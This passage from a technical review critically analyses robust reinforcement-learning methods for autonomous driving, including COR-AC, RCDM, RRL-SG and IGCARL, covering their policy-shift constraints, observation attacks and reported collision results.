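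The limit is stricter for unlikely actions. If the chance of moving left is 1%, the same divergence allows it to rise only to about 1.2%. This is useful in traffic, where an unlikely action may be dangerous.

These figures assume the same divergence in every state, but the constraint applies only to the average. Three ways of using up the whole allowance show how much this matters:

| Pattern of shifts | How often it can occur |
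|---|---|
| 50% becomes 50.8% | At every step |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) becomes (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | About once in 960 steps |
| Certain to keep the lane becomes certain to leave it | Once in 20,000 steps |

An episode lasts 200 steps, so the last row amounts to one complete reversal per 100 episodes. That reversal could come at the worst moment, such as when another car is alongside. However, small shifts at every step alter more decisions in total, about 1.7 per episode, because the divergence grows with the square of the change.

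### An average limit and a limit in every state

If the limit of 0.00005 held in every state, the theorem of Zhang and colleagues would give a useful guarantee. The settings include a "decay factor" of 0.95, presumably the discount factor. With this value, the theorem's constant is about 762 times the largest reward, compared with 19,802 times in the earlier example. The largest reward is about 1, so a shift of 0.0083 could reduce the return by at most 6 or 7, out of a maximum of about 20.

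COR-AC's constraint doesn't provide this guarantee, for two reasons. It averages over states, and it gives the attacker only one perturbation per batch. The three quantities are related as follows:

max over Δ of the average shift ≤ average over states of the max shift ≤ max shift in any state.

COR-AC limits the left quantity. The fixed penalty of Zhang and colleagues targets the middle quantity because it searches for a new false observation in each state, while their theorem requires the right quantity.

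The gap on the left can be large. For example, inflating the readings might cause a shift of 0.001 in half of all states and none in the rest, while deflating them causes the same shift only in the other half. An attacker who can choose separately in each state then causes an average shift of 0.001, twice the 0.0005 caused by an attacker who must make one choice for all states.

The average policy shift also depends on which samples are included. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) presents a driving defence against an attacker who has a limited budget and so attacks only some of the time. The defence limits the policy shift only on attacked samples, because the others have a shift of zero and would dilute the average. COR-AC perturbs every sample in the batch, but samples from a long stretch of empty road can similarly dilute its average if the policy would keep the car in its lane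 there whatever the readings.

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, add that an average limit doesn't show which states are unsafe. Their example is emergency braking. A car that can brake at 5 m/s² needs about 78 metres to stop from 28 m/s, so no policy can prevent a collision if a stationary obstacle is closer than that. An average limit doesn't distinguish such states from those in which a good policy would be safe.

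Their remedy gives each starting state its own dual variable. There are too many states to store these variables in a list, so a second neural network takes the state as input and outputs λ(s). λ(s) keeps growing for states where no policy can meet the limit, which identifies those states. In their experiments, this method had fewer violations and higher average rewards than earlier ones. A stricter limit can't raise the best attainable reward, so the higher rewards probably came from more effective training.

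The same approach could apply to policy shift. The limit on shift can be met in every state, because a policy that ignores its observations has no shift anywhere. Training would be harder, though. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the usual dual update causes severe oscillations when a network supplies the dual variables. Its method instead trains the network by regression towards a target value.

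The threshold would also have to be much looser. Suppose the attacker can scale the gap to the vehicle ahead separately from the other inputs, and the limit of 0.00005 holds in every state. Reducing the gap by a fifth can then change the probability of moving left by at most 0.83 percentage points. Seventeen such reductions take the gap from 200 metres to less than 5. The probability of moving left could therefore change by only about 14 percentage points between an open road and an imminent collision, so the car would hardly respond to the vehicle in front. An average limit still allows the policy to change sharply at certain distances, provided the car is rarely near them.

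### Results in simulated traffic

He and colleagues ran their experiments in SUMO, a traffic simulator. They set the traffic density by changing the probability that a new vehicle enters the road each second: 0.035 for low density, 0.14 for normal and 0.245 for high. They did all training at normal density.

The actor is a small network with one hidden layer of 128 units and about 2,600 parameters. The baselines are a deep Q-network (DQN), PPO and the discrete version of SAC, none of which has a defence against false observations. Each algorithm was trained five times with different random seeds. In the tests, every agent received observations falsified by the Bayesian search.

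The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the return, the policy shift as a multiple of the threshold, and the number of collisions. The first group of rows covers the last 2,000 training steps, when the agents acted on true observations.

| Traffic and measure | DQN | PPO | SAC | COR-AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal, end of training** | | | | |
| Return | 93.0 ± 11.3 | 111.0 ± 16.0 | 120.4 ± 15.7 | 121.4 ± 18.2 |
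| Collisions | 2.20 | 4.20 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| **Low, attacked** | | | | |
| Return | 155.8 ± 23.0 | 145.5 ± 13.8 | 169.5 ± 30.9 | 181.2 ± 7.6 |
| Shift ÷ threshold | 5.4 | 68.2 | 46.4 | 0.59 |
| Collisions | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Normal, attacked** | | | | |
| Return | 92.1 ± 27.7 | 113.6 ± 10.5 | 128.7 ± 19.8 | 134.1 ± 13.5 |
| Shift ÷ threshold | 5.3 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 0.68 |
| Collisions | 2.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
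| **High, attacked** | | | | |
| Return | 28.0 ± 16.1 | 86.8 ± 9.5 | 92.8 ± 26.6 | 100.8 ± 12.6 |
| Shift ÷ threshold | 78.6 | 187 | 40.4 | 0.73 |
| Collisions | 6.05 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.40 |

These returns must be undiscounted totals over a 200-step episode, since a discounted return at γ = 0.95 could hardly exceed 20. Most of the total comes from speed. At low density, COR-AC averaged 32.1 m/s, which gives a speed reward of about 183 over 200 steps, and its return was 181.

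The clearest result is that COR-AC's policy shift was between 18 and 78 times smaller than SAC's. Its average shift stayed below the threshold at all three traffic densities, including two that were not used in training. The limit might easily have failed in heavier traffic, because the algorithm enforced it only on the training data.

The gains in return are much less certain. COR-AC had the highest average return at every density, but its lead over SAC was 11.7, 5.4 and 8.0 points, always less than SAC's standard deviation. At the end of training the lead was one point, or 0.8%. COR-AC's returns varied less than SAC's in all three tests, which counts in its favour. PPO's returns varied even less at normal and high density, but their average was lower.

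The collision averages are based on very few collisions. Those from the end of training are all multiples of 0.2, which is consistent with one count from each of the five runs. COR-AC's 1.2 and SAC's 1.4 would then mean six and seven collisions, a difference that He and colleagues describe as an improvement in safety of about 17%. The test averages are all multiples of 0.05, which suggests twenty counts, probably of ten episodes each. If so, the totals at normal density were 6 for PPO, 11 for COR-AC, 14 for SAC and 50 for DQN. PPO's lead over COR-AC could easily be due to chance. At high density, COR-AC had 28 collisions, while PPO and SAC had 36 each.

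The return is also a poor measure of safety, because the penalty for a collision is 0.1, the same amount the car loses by driving 3.5 m/s slower for a single step.

### Whether the lower shift protects the car

The robustness score in these tests is the same quantity that COR-AC limits in training, and the attack uses the same search and bounds. None of the other algorithms was trained to keep this quantity low. The score shows that the constraint worked, but it doesn't measure how the car would cope with a different attack. The results may differ greatly under another attack, as they did for the penalised Hopper agent of Zhang and colleagues.

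Part of the gap between COR-AC and SAC may also come from how random their policies are. Suppose a false reading always cuts the odds of keeping the lane by 40%. If the odds start out even, the probability falls from 50% to 37.5%, and the JS divergence is about 0.011 in base-2 units. If they start at 3,000 to 1, the probability falls from 99.97% to 99.94%, and the divergence is about 0.00002, nearly 600 times smaller, even though the network responds just as strongly. SAC's entropy term pushes its policy away from such extreme probabilities, while COR-AC's policy can become that extreme. An agent with the bell-curve policies discussed earlier could lower its measured shift by acting more randomly, but one that chooses from a short list of actions can also lower it by becoming nearly certain.

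DQN's results fit this explanation. It had no robustness training and normally takes the action with the highest estimated value, yet its shift was well below SAC's at low and normal density. He and colleagues don't explain how they calculated a divergence for an algorithm that has no action probabilities. Comparing the policies' entropy, or counting how often the attack changed the most likely action, would help to distinguish a policy that is certain from one that is steady under attack.

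The size of the shift was also a poor guide to which of the four algorithms drove most safely. At normal density, PPO had the largest shift and the fewest collisions, while DQN had the second-smallest shift and the most collisions. The algorithms differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that reducing the shift is useless.

The attack may have done little harm to any of the agents, even the unprotected ones, and if so, the experiment can't show that the constraint prevents losses. At normal density, DQN's average return was one point lower under attack than at the end of training, and the other three algorithms' returns were higher. The comparison is imperfect, because the agents were still learning during the last training steps and may have selected their actions differently in the tests. PPO changed the most, slowing from 28.9 to 22.2 m/s while its collisions fell from 4.2 to 0.3.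 The attack could have caused this by making PPO change lanes less often, but so could a difference in testing procedure. Running the same finished policies with and without the attack would isolate its effect, but the published results don't include that test.

In a later algorithm for a similar highway task, *Towards safe autonomous driving* replaces the Bayesian search with an attacking agent that learns during training. This agent could respond to each traffic situation separately, which would make the test harder. But it still tries to cause the largest average shift, so the test doesn't show how the car would fare against an attacker trying to cause collisions.

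### The version without the constraint

He and colleagues also trained a version with every term involving the constraint removed, using five random seeds at normal density. It made no progress at all. They suggest two explanations. The constraint may encourage the agent to explore and so keep it from settling on a poor policy early, or it may help by giving the policy's gradient more directions in which to move. (Adding a second hidden layer to the full algorithm, by contrast, made little difference.)

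Another possible explanation is the missing entropy term. Without its constraint, COR-AC is almost identical to discrete SAC without its entropy terms, an algorithm known to learn badly. Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025), in *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, tested that algorithm on 20 Atari video games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. It scored −0.006 with one actor update at a time and −0.010 with ten. With entropy restored only in the actor's objective, it scored 0.92.

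Asad and colleagues found that the policy's entropy dropped sharply when they removed these terms, which left the agent with too little exploration. An actor that only follows the critic's estimates tends to commit to whichever action looks best early on, when the estimates are still mostly wrong. The agent then rarely tries other actions, so the critic gets little data to correct those estimates. For example, a car that settled on keeping its lane would learn very little about overtaking.

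Asad and colleagues found that penalising each new policy for moving too far from the previous one can also help. Without entropy terms, the best objective of this kind scored 1.12 with ten actor updates at a time, but did no better than random play with a single update. This makes the first explanation of He and colleagues more plausible, since a limit on policy shift might also stop the actor from committing too early. But the limit would not always prevent this, because a policy that always keeps its lane has no shift and so satisfies the constraint, even though it has no entropy and never explores.

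The failed version therefore shows that this actor-critic needs some form of regularisation, but not that it has to be a limit on policy shift. The comparison with SAC is more informative, because SAC has nearly the same updates but uses an entropy term instead of the constraint. COR-AC and SAC reached almost the same return by the end of training. Adding the shift constraint to SAC alongside its entropy term would separate the two effects and show whether the shift stays low when the entropy term keeps the policy from becoming nearly deterministic.

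## Several bounds at once in merging and in joint control of speed and lane

COR-AC puts one limit on one decision, the choice of lane. The same research group later added more limits and more kinds of disturbance, and extended the work to merging and speed control.

### A second bound for merging

He, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Highway On-Ramps*, train a car to merge onto a highway under two kinds of disturbance. One comes from a second agent that learns to thwart the car by disturbing the environment, which can represent altered dynamics such as a loss of grip on the road. The other is an attack on the observations, which searches for the false reading that changes the policy most. Unlike COR-AC's search, this attack is white-box, meaning it uses the internals of the policy network.

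The algorithm bounds how much an attack can change both the policy and the action-value function, Q(s, a). The second bound probably limits how much the critic's estimates change when it receives the false observation instead of the true one. The critic doesn't drive the car, so this bound can help only during training, by keeping the estimates similar in nearly identical situations. One variant of Shen and colleagues' penalty served the same purpose.

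A change in value could also mean the return the car loses by acting on the false reading, which policy shift doesn't measure. Suppose keeping the lane has a value of 15, and an attack moves a probability of 0.2 from keeping the lane to moving left. If moving left has a value of 14, the expected loss is 0.2. If another car is in that lane and moving left has a value of only 5, the expected loss is 2, although the policy shift is the same. A bound on this loss would be closer to what matters, but would work only if the critic's estimates were accurate.

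Both kinds of value bound are measured in units of reward, so a designer who rescales the rewards must also change the thresholds on value, which isn't necessary for a threshold on policy shift.

A Lagrangian can handle several limits by giving each its own dual variable, but some of the limits may have no effect. In the earlier one-variable example, a policy of strength x has a return of 2x − x² and a shift of x². Suppose the shift is limited to 0.25 and a value change of 2x is limited to 0.8. The second limit forces x down to 0.4, where the shift is only 0.16. The dual variable for the shift then falls to zero, and the one for the value change settles at 0.6.

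He, Lou and colleagues report favourable comparisons with other algorithms at three traffic densities.

### Separate agents for speed and lane

COR-AC left the car's speed to a separate car-following model. But a false reading that makes a car swerve is more dangerous at high speed, so it makes sense to coordinate the choices of speed and lane. *Robust Multiagent Reinforcement Learning toward Coordinated Decision-Making of Automated Vehicles* (He, Chen and Lv, 2023) uses one agent for each choice. The speed agent chooses a speed of up to 35 m/s, and the lane agent then keeps the lane or moves left or right. Each agent observes the same 16 readings as COR-AC, plus the other agent's latest action. They share a reward for speed, comfort and safety, with a deduction for turning too sharply above 30 m/s. At 30 m/s, the limit is about 14 degrees per second.

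The speed agent draws its speed from a bell curve, and its network computes both the mean μ and the spread σ. If noise in the readings changes these to μ̃ and σ̃, the policy shift is the KL divergence

C_speed = ln(σ̃/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ̃)²] / (2σ̃²) − ½.

The lane agent has a probability p(a) for each of its three actions, which noise changes to p̃(a). Its shift is

C_lane = Σₐ p(a) ln[p(a)/p̃(a)].

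Both formulas hold the other agent's action fixed.

The thresholds are 0.05 for speed and 0.001 for the lane. The speed threshold allows the mean speed to move by about 0.32σ if the spread doesn't change, or the spread to grow by about 27% or shrink by about 19% if the mean doesn't change. The lane threshold allows a probability of 50% to become about 52%.

The two limits together also bound the shift in the joint decision. The KL divergence for a pair of choices equals the divergence for the first choice plus the expected divergence for the second, given the first. The average joint divergence is therefore at most 0.051. A single limit of 0.051 on the pair would be much looser for the lane agent, because its choice could account for nearly all of the allowed divergence, enough to change a probability of 50% to about 66%.

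### Solving the problem from the last step

The aim is to maximize expected total reward while keeping each agent's average shift within its threshold at every time step. He and colleagues work backwards from the last step, T, because a decision can't affect rewards the car has already received.

At step T only one reward remains, and the Lagrangian is

L_T = E[r_T] + λ_speed (ε_speed − C_speed) + λ_lane (ε_lane − C_lane).

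As with a single limit, the best policies maximise the minimum of L_T over the dual variables, but the algorithm reverses the order and minimises, over the dual variables, the maximum of L_T over policies. He and colleagues justify the swap on the grounds that the constraints are convex and the objective is linear. Those properties hold when the problem is written in terms of probabilities, not network weights.

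An action at step T − 1 earns a reward and also affects which state the car will be in at step T. Its value is

Q_{T−1} = r_{T−1} + E[r_T − λ*_speed C_speed − λ*_lane C_lane],

where the expectation uses the policies and dual variables already found for step T. The terms λ*ε don't appear because they are the same whatever the car does at T − 1. The Lagrangian for this step has the same form as before, with Q_{T−1} in place of the final reward:

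L_{T−1} = E[Q_{T−1}] + λ_speed (ε_speed − C_speed) + λ_lane (ε_lane − C_lane).

Here the dual variables and shifts are those of step T − 1. Solving this problem gives the policies for that step, and the same argument applies to T − 2 and every earlier step. The deductions for future shifts accumulate in Q, as they do in COR-AC's critic.

This derivation has two dual variables for each step, or 400 for an episode of 200 steps. The algorithm keeps only two in total, one for each agent. It builds on PPO, so it learns from newly collected driving data instead of a replay buffer. Each actor maximises PPO's usual objective minus its own λC, and each critic's target includes the same kind of deduction.

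### Random noise instead of an attacker

The shift in this method comes from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, so training limits the average shift under noise and doesn't have to search for the worst false reading.

Limiting the policy's shift under random noise is much less demanding than limiting it under attack. Suppose that small errors in the 16 readings have a roughly linear effect on the policy. Random errors partly cancel, while an attacker can choose them all to push the policy the same way. For the same overall size of error, the attacker can move the policy's output four times as far as typical noise does. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, so the divergence is sixteen times as large. An attacker can also push the car towards the same mistake at every step, whereas random noise may push it back at the next step.

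Random noise is a reasonable model of an imperfect sensor, but the size of this noise is hard to interpret because He and colleagues normalise the readings without giving the scale. Noise added before normalisation would mean errors of about a metre or a metre per second. The same noise would obscure most of the information if it were added after normalisation to inputs that range from 0 to 1.

### Results at each traffic density

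The tests ran in SUMO, where a new vehicle entered the road each second with probability 0.07, 0.14 or 0.21. All training used 0.14. RCDM is the method that limits policy shift, and the baselines are a pair of SAC agents and a multi-agent version of PPO, both without that limit. Each cell gives the mean return with its standard deviation, then the average number of collisions per ten episodes.

| Traffic and noise | SAC | Multi-agent PPO | RCDM |
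|---|---|---|---|
| Low, none | 262 ± 85; 3.63 | 222 ± 22; 0 | 353 ± 12; 0 |
| Low, Gaussian | 247 ± 53; 3.63 | 112 ± 85; 3.00 | 332 ± 25; 0.11 |
| Normal, none | 171 ± 112; 5.78 | 136 ± 68; 1.04 | 338 ± 51; 0.59 |
| Normal, Gaussian | 156 ± 91; 6.19 | 114 ± 81; 2.81 | 333 ± 54; 0.95 |
| Normal, Laplacian | 217 ± 87; 3.08 | 146 ± 60; 4.06 | 331 ± 50; 1.00 |
| High, none | 109 ± 82; 7.21 | 206 ± 70; 0.78 | 306 ± 43; 0.21 |
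| High, Gaussian | 95 ± 53; 7.90 | 69 ± 61; 2.21 | 312 ± 27; 1.05 |

RCDM had the highest return in every row, and noise changed that return by 6% at most. Its collisions are less reassuring. At high density, Gaussian noise raised them from 0.21 to 1.05 per ten episodes, while the return went up slightly. The headline figure, an average safety improvement of about 81% over the baselines under noise, hides this fivefold increase. (The label for the noisy tests at low and high density also denotes agents that trained on noisy readings, so the rows with and without noise may not describe the same PPO and RCDM agents.)

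The limit on the speed shift probably contributed little to RCDM's advantage. At normal density with Gaussian noise, the average of the speed and lane shifts was 0.0009 for RCDM, 0.0018 for SAC and 0.0022 for PPO. Neither shift can be negative, so even PPO's speed shift was at most 0.0044, less than a tenth of the threshold. The unconstrained methods therefore satisfied the limit too. If the speed shift was also this small late in training, the dual variable for speed would have fallen towards zero. The limit may still have mattered earlier in training, and the limit on the lane shift may have mattered throughout.

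RCDM's large lead without noise has to come from better training, as do the higher rewards of Ma and colleagues' method. Multi-agent PPO averaged only 22 m/s in light traffic, compared with RCDM's 32, so it seems to have learned poorly. RCDM also uses a separate critic for each agent, while multi-agent PPO usually trains its critic on information from all agents. He and colleagues don't report running RCDM without its two constraints, which would show how much the constraints contribute.

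RCDM didn't train on Laplacian noise, which produces large errors more often than Gaussian noise. Switching from Gaussian to Laplacian noise raised the measured KL divergence about tenfold for RCDM and nineteenfold for the baselines. The Laplacian noise had twice the variance, which should only roughly double a small KL divergence, and the paper doesn't explain the larger increase.

### A return to the fixed penalty

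He, Huang and Lv (2023), in *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, use neither a threshold nor a dual variable. The actor in their adversarial robust actor-critic maximises the average of

Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a) − β(1 − α) JS(π(·|s), π(·|s̃)) + αβ Σₐ Δ(a) Q(s, a).

The weights α and β are constants, so this is a fixed penalty on policy shift with weight β(1 − α). An adversary network supplies the false observation s̃ and a distribution Δ over the car's actions. It is trained alongside the actor to make the shift large and the value of actions drawn from Δ small.

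The last term is meant to represent altered dynamics, but it models them as a bad choice of action. It doesn't affect the actor's gradient, because neither Δ nor Q depends on the actor's weights, but it adds the critic's own estimates to the critic's target a second time. With a discount factor of 0.95, the estimates can grow without limit unless αβ is below about 0.05. The convergence argument by He and colleagues misses this condition because it treats the term as part of the reward.

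### The safety mask

The car in this design can accelerate, brake, keep its speed and lane, or move left or right. Before it acts, a rule-based safety mask sets the probability of some actions to zero and rescales the rest. The rules come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model proposed by Intel that calculates how far one vehicle must stay behind another. The minimum distance is

D = v_r T + ½a_r T² − jT³/6 + (v_r + a_r T − ½jT²)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f),

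where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and a_r is the rear vehicle's initial acceleration. The rear vehicle builds up its braking at a rate j over a time T, then brakes steadily at b_r until it stops. The front vehicle brakes at b_f. For example, suppose the rear vehicle is travelling at a steady 30 m/s and takes one second to reach a deceleration of 4 m/s², while the front vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² from 25 m/s. The minimum distance is then about 88 metres.

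The mask bars acceleration if the vehicle in front is closer than the minimum, and braking if the vehicle behind is too close. It bars a lane change if the nearest vehicle ahead or behind in the target lane is closer than a larger minimum.

The mask never bars keeping the current speed and lane, and it never forces the car to brake. If the car is closing on a slow vehicle ahead, with another vehicle close behind and traffic on both sides, the mask bars every action except keeping the current speed and lane, which would lead to a collision. The mask therefore can't guarantee safety by itself, and He and colleagues leave theoretical guarantees to future research.

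### How much the mask contributes

RRL-SG, the full method with the mask, had no collisions in any highway test. The baselines included COR-AC under the name OARL. The table gives average collisions per ten episodes, first without an attack and then with the trained adversary falsifying the observations.

| Traffic | PPO | SAC | COR-AC | RRL-SG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.88 / 7.86 | 0.06 / 1.30 | 0.02 / 0.22 | 0 / 0 |
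| Normal | 1.32 / 9.02 | 0.28 / 4.14 | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0 / 0 |
| High | 4.24 / 9.92 | 0.72 / 6.42 | 2.18 / 1.58 | 0 / 0 |

This experiment includes the comparison missing from the original COR-AC tests, and the result favours COR-AC. The attack greatly increased SAC's collisions but made little difference to COR-AC's at normal density, and COR-AC had fewer collisions under attack at high density. COR-AC's policy shift was hundreds of times smaller than SAC's. As in the original tests, the attack was designed to maximise the policy shift rather than to cause collisions.

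Without an attack, COR-AC had about three times as many collisions as SAC at high density. All the averages are multiples of 0.02, which is consistent with 500 episodes per test. If so, COR-AC had 109 collisions and SAC had 36, a difference too large to explain by chance in individual episodes. False readings can't have caused these collisions, so a smaller policy shift wouldn't have prevented them.

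The mask is therefore the most likely reason for the bulk of RRL-SG's advantage over COR-AC. The attack added at most 0.2 collisions per ten episodes for COR-AC, so a steadier policy could help only a little. He and colleagues also credit the mask with reducing collisions during training, but they report no version without it, so exactly how much it contributes is unknown. Removing the mask from a trained agent would exaggerate its importance, because the agent has never experienced the actions it blocks. Fairer tests would train RRL-SG without the mask and SAC with it.

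The paper describes the mask's input only as the agent's state, so it is unclear whether the mask uses the true state or the attacked one. This matters because a mask that receives the true distances during an attack can block dangerous actions however badly the adversary misleads the policy. A real car would need a second, trustworthy set of sensors to supply those distances.

### A real vehicle and a nearly certain policy

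He and colleagues also installed the trained policies on a small low-speed vehicle in an empty laboratory space of 8 by 8 metres. The vehicle was supposed to drive straight, and the attack began halfway through each run. All five SAC policies turned off course, as did four of the five PPO policies, one of the five COR-AC policies and none of the RRL-SG policies. There was nothing to hit, so the mask probably had little effect, and the penalty may explain why the RRL-SG policies stayed on course. But RRL-SG did better than COR-AC by only one run.

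The published action probabilities show how RRL-SG kept its shift so small. In one example, its probability of accelerating was almost exactly 1 with and without the attack. The attack raised its probability of turning right from about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which multiplied the odds of turning right, relative to accelerating, by about 170,000. The same odds rose less than sevenfold for a Q-network baseline, but this was enough to make the vehicle turn.

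The ratios show that RRL-SG's network responded strongly to the attack, but its action stayed the same because its preference for accelerating was so large. They don't show which network is more sensitive, because the two networks' outputs have different scales. A large preference protects the car when there is no traffic. In traffic, the car must sometimes switch between actions, and its preference for either one has to be small near the switching point, so it can't provide the same protection there.

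### Bounds in continuous control

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) returned to explicit bounds in *Toward Trustworthy Policy Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, this time for policies that output continuous controls. Their robust constrained actor-critic limits how much false observations and disturbed dynamics can affect the policy. The components they list don't include a safety mask, and the car sometimes crashes.

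At an intersection, the constrained method crashed in 2% of test episodes without an attack and 12% with one. SAC's crash rate rose from 5% to 55%, and PPO's from 20% to 65%. On a highway ramp, the constrained method crashed in 12% of episodes without an attack and 13% with one, compared with 28% and 24% for SAC. The attack didn't greatly increase crashes for any method on the ramp, so the constrained method's lower rate there mostly reflects better driving on accurate readings.

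## Defences trained against attacks that aim at collisions

Most of the attacks described so far search for the false reading that changes the policy most. They fairly test a method that limits policy shift, but an attacker who wanted the car to crash would often choose a different reading.

### The largest shift and the most dangerous one

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, 25 metres from a stopped vehicle, and its policy calls for braking at 5 m/s². It would stop after 22.5 metres. An attacker can make it brake at either 7.6 m/s² or 4 m/s² instead. An attack that maximises policy shift makes the car brake harder, which changes the action by 2.6 m/s² and does no harm if nobody is close behind. Weaker braking changes the action by only 1 m/s², but the car hits the stopped vehicle at 5 m/s.

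In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) show more generally how the size and direction of a policy shift matter. They treat an observation attack as replacing the agent's policy with another from a set of reachable policies, and prove that at least one of the most damaging policies is always on the set's outer edge. A policy is on the edge if no reachable policy lies further from the original in the same direction. An attacker can therefore do the most damage by pushing the policy as far as possible in the right direction, which depends on the environment. In the braking example, the edge consists of 7.6 and 4 m/s², and only 4 m/s² causes a crash.

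The best direction can also depend on what happens later. Sun and colleagues call an attack myopic if it doesn't plan ahead. In their example, a myopic attacker only stops the agent from taking its best action at the current step, while the strongest attacker gradually leads the agent into a trap.

Small errors in acceleration can build up in this way. An attack that adds 0.5 m/s² for five seconds leaves the car 6.25 metres ahead of where it should be and 2.5 m/s too fast. If the error changes sign every second, the car ends up only 1.25 metres ahead. The squared action difference is 0.25 throughout both attacks, so they count equally against a limit on its average.

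The attack that maximises policy shift is still a useful test. Zhang and colleagues found that it usually did more damage than random noise or the attack that used the training critic. But attacks designed to lower the return can do much more damage. In one example from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, the older robust Sarsa attack only made a simulated robot stop, which still earned a small positive reward, while the learned adversary made it move backwards.

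The same amount of shift can also be harmful in one driving scenario but not in another. In the 2025 experiments by He and colleagues on continuous control, PPO had a robustness score of 0.17 both at the intersection and on the highway ramp. Lower scores are better, and the score probably measures policy shift, as in the group's earlier work. The attack more than tripled PPO's crash rate at the intersection, but on the ramp the rate was 23% with or without it. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied attacks linked across time steps in tasks outside driving. In *TCRL*, they warn that training a policy to give similar outputs for similar inputs may not reliably improve worst-case performance in continuous control.

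### A bound on cost as well as shift

*Trustworthy autonomous driving via defense-aware robust reinforcement learning against worst-case observational perturbations* (He, Huang and Lv, 2024) trains the car against an attacker that tries to cause collisions. Later papers call this method DARRL. The attacker approximates the false readings that would do most to cause safety violations. The defender maximises return while keeping both the policy and the cost under attack within set bounds. In safe reinforcement learning, "cost" means a signal, separate from the reward, that records harmful events such as collisions.

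In the braking example, a bound on cost would rule out the weaker braking and allow the harder braking. But the agent has to learn from experience which actions lead to collisions, and a car that drives fairly well provides few examples. Policy shift is easier to measure, because it only requires running the policy on the true and false observations and comparing the outputs. A bound on shift can therefore restrain the policy while the cost estimates are still poor, even though shift is a cruder measure of danger.

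He and colleagues tested DARRL on a highway, an on-ramp and an intersection, and reported that it drove reliably under attack. Two later papers compared their own methods with DARRL and reported less favourable results for it.

### An attacker that plans ahead

The first of these methods is IGCARL, which Fan and colleagues present in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*. The car has to turn left across traffic at a simulated intersection where no signal stops the oncoming vehicles. It observes 20 numbers: its own speed and heading, and the distance, direction and velocity of each of the six nearest vehicles. It controls only its acceleration, which can range from −7.6 to 7.6 m/s². The top speed is 15 m/s, and an episode lasts at most 30 steps.

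At each step the car's reward is its speed divided by the top speed, minus 1 if it collides. A collision therefore directly reduces the reward by only as much as standing still for one step instead of driving at top speed. The car may also lose later rewards if the collision ends the episode, but its incentive to be careful is still fairly weak.

The attacker is a separate SAC agent that receives the true observation. Its reward is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. At each step it chooses a target acceleration for the car, and a gradient search looks for a small change to the readings that moves the car's output towards that target. This division of work, which is similar to that of Sun and colleagues, means the attacker has to learn one number per step instead of 20 separate changes. Its critic estimates future collisions, so it can learn to use several steps with little immediate effect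 to set up a crash later.

Fan and colleagues want the attacker to find crashes, so they reward it only for collisions instead of giving it the negative of the car's reward. With the negative reward, the attacker would gain up to 1 for every step it kept the car still, but only 1 directly for a collision. It might therefore learn to make the car stop, much as the robust Sarsa attack did with the robot.

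### Two limits on the driving policy

The car trains while this attacker falsifies its readings. Unlike COR-AC, IGCARL therefore learns from situations that a deceived car gets into. Write o for a true observation and o′ for the attacked one. The driving policy maximises expected return subject to

C₁ = E[Q_adv(o, π(o))] ≤ ε₁,

C₂ = E[‖π(o) − π(o′)‖²] ≤ ε₂.

Both thresholds are 0.01. Q_adv is the lower of the estimates from the attacker's two critics.

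The first limit, on C₁, concerns the car's actions when its readings are accurate. Q_adv(o, a) estimates the attacker's future reward if it tries to make the car choose acceleration a now and then continues its attack. With accurate readings the car would choose π(o) anyway, so Q_adv(o, π(o)) estimates the attacker's future reward if it leaves the current readings unchanged and resumes its attack afterwards.

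Fan and colleagues added this limit because training under attack can make a policy worse on accurate readings. In their illustration, a car trained without the limit accelerates into another vehicle despite accurate readings, while a car trained with it brakes.

The published equations don't support reading the threshold of 0.01 as a 1% risk of collision, because SAC adds a bonus for randomness to its critic's estimates. The attacker's bonus has a weight of 0.1. If the attacker chose its target uniformly from −1 to 1, its entropy would be 0.69 nats, and the bonus would add 0.069 for each future step, about seven times the threshold. If it chose from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the entropy would be −0.88 nats (entropy can be negative for continuous quantities), and each future step would subtract about 0.09. A change in the attacker's randomness could therefore break or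 satisfy the limit without any change in the risk of collision.

The second limit, on C₂, restricts policy shift. COR-AC measures the shift under the reading that changes the policy most, whereas IGCARL measures it under the reading that its collision-seeking attacker chooses. IGCARL's training therefore concentrates on shifts that help this attacker. It may leave larger shifts in other directions, which would matter if a different attacker could exploit them.

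The actor maximises the average of

Q(o, π(o)) − λ₁(C₁ − ε₁) − λ₂(C₂ − ε₂),

where Q is the lower estimate from the car's own two critics. Each limit has its own dual variable, which follows the usual update with a step size of 0.00005. The car's critics learn from rewards alone, without the deductions for future policy shift that COR-AC makes. The limit on shift therefore gives the car no reason to avoid traffic in which it would be easy to mislead. The limit on collision risk partly makes up for this, because the attacker's critics look ahead.

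### The shift threshold in metres per second squared

What ε₂ = 0.01 means in practice depends on the scale of the actions. Fan and colleagues define the action as an acceleration in metres per second squared, but they don't specify whether the limit applies on that scale or after rescaling actions to run from −1 to 1, as many implementations do. The table compares the two possibilities.

| What an average squared difference of 0.01 allows | Action in m/s² | Action scaled to ±1 |
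|---|---|---|
| The same error at every step | 0.1 m/s² | 0.76 m/s² |
| Distance gained if that error lasts four seconds | 0.8 m | 6.1 m |
| One error in 30 steps, with no other shift | 0.55 m/s² | 4.2 m/s² |

The limit seems more likely to apply to scaled actions. To illustrate it, Fan and colleagues show an attack that changes braking from 5 to 6 m/s². The squared difference is 1 in the original units, a hundred times the threshold of 0.01, but only about 0.017 after scaling. They also remark that action changes of around 0.2 could make the ride unpleasant. Passengers would hardly notice a change of 0.2 m/s², but they would notice 1.5 m/s², which is what a scaled change of 0.2 equals.

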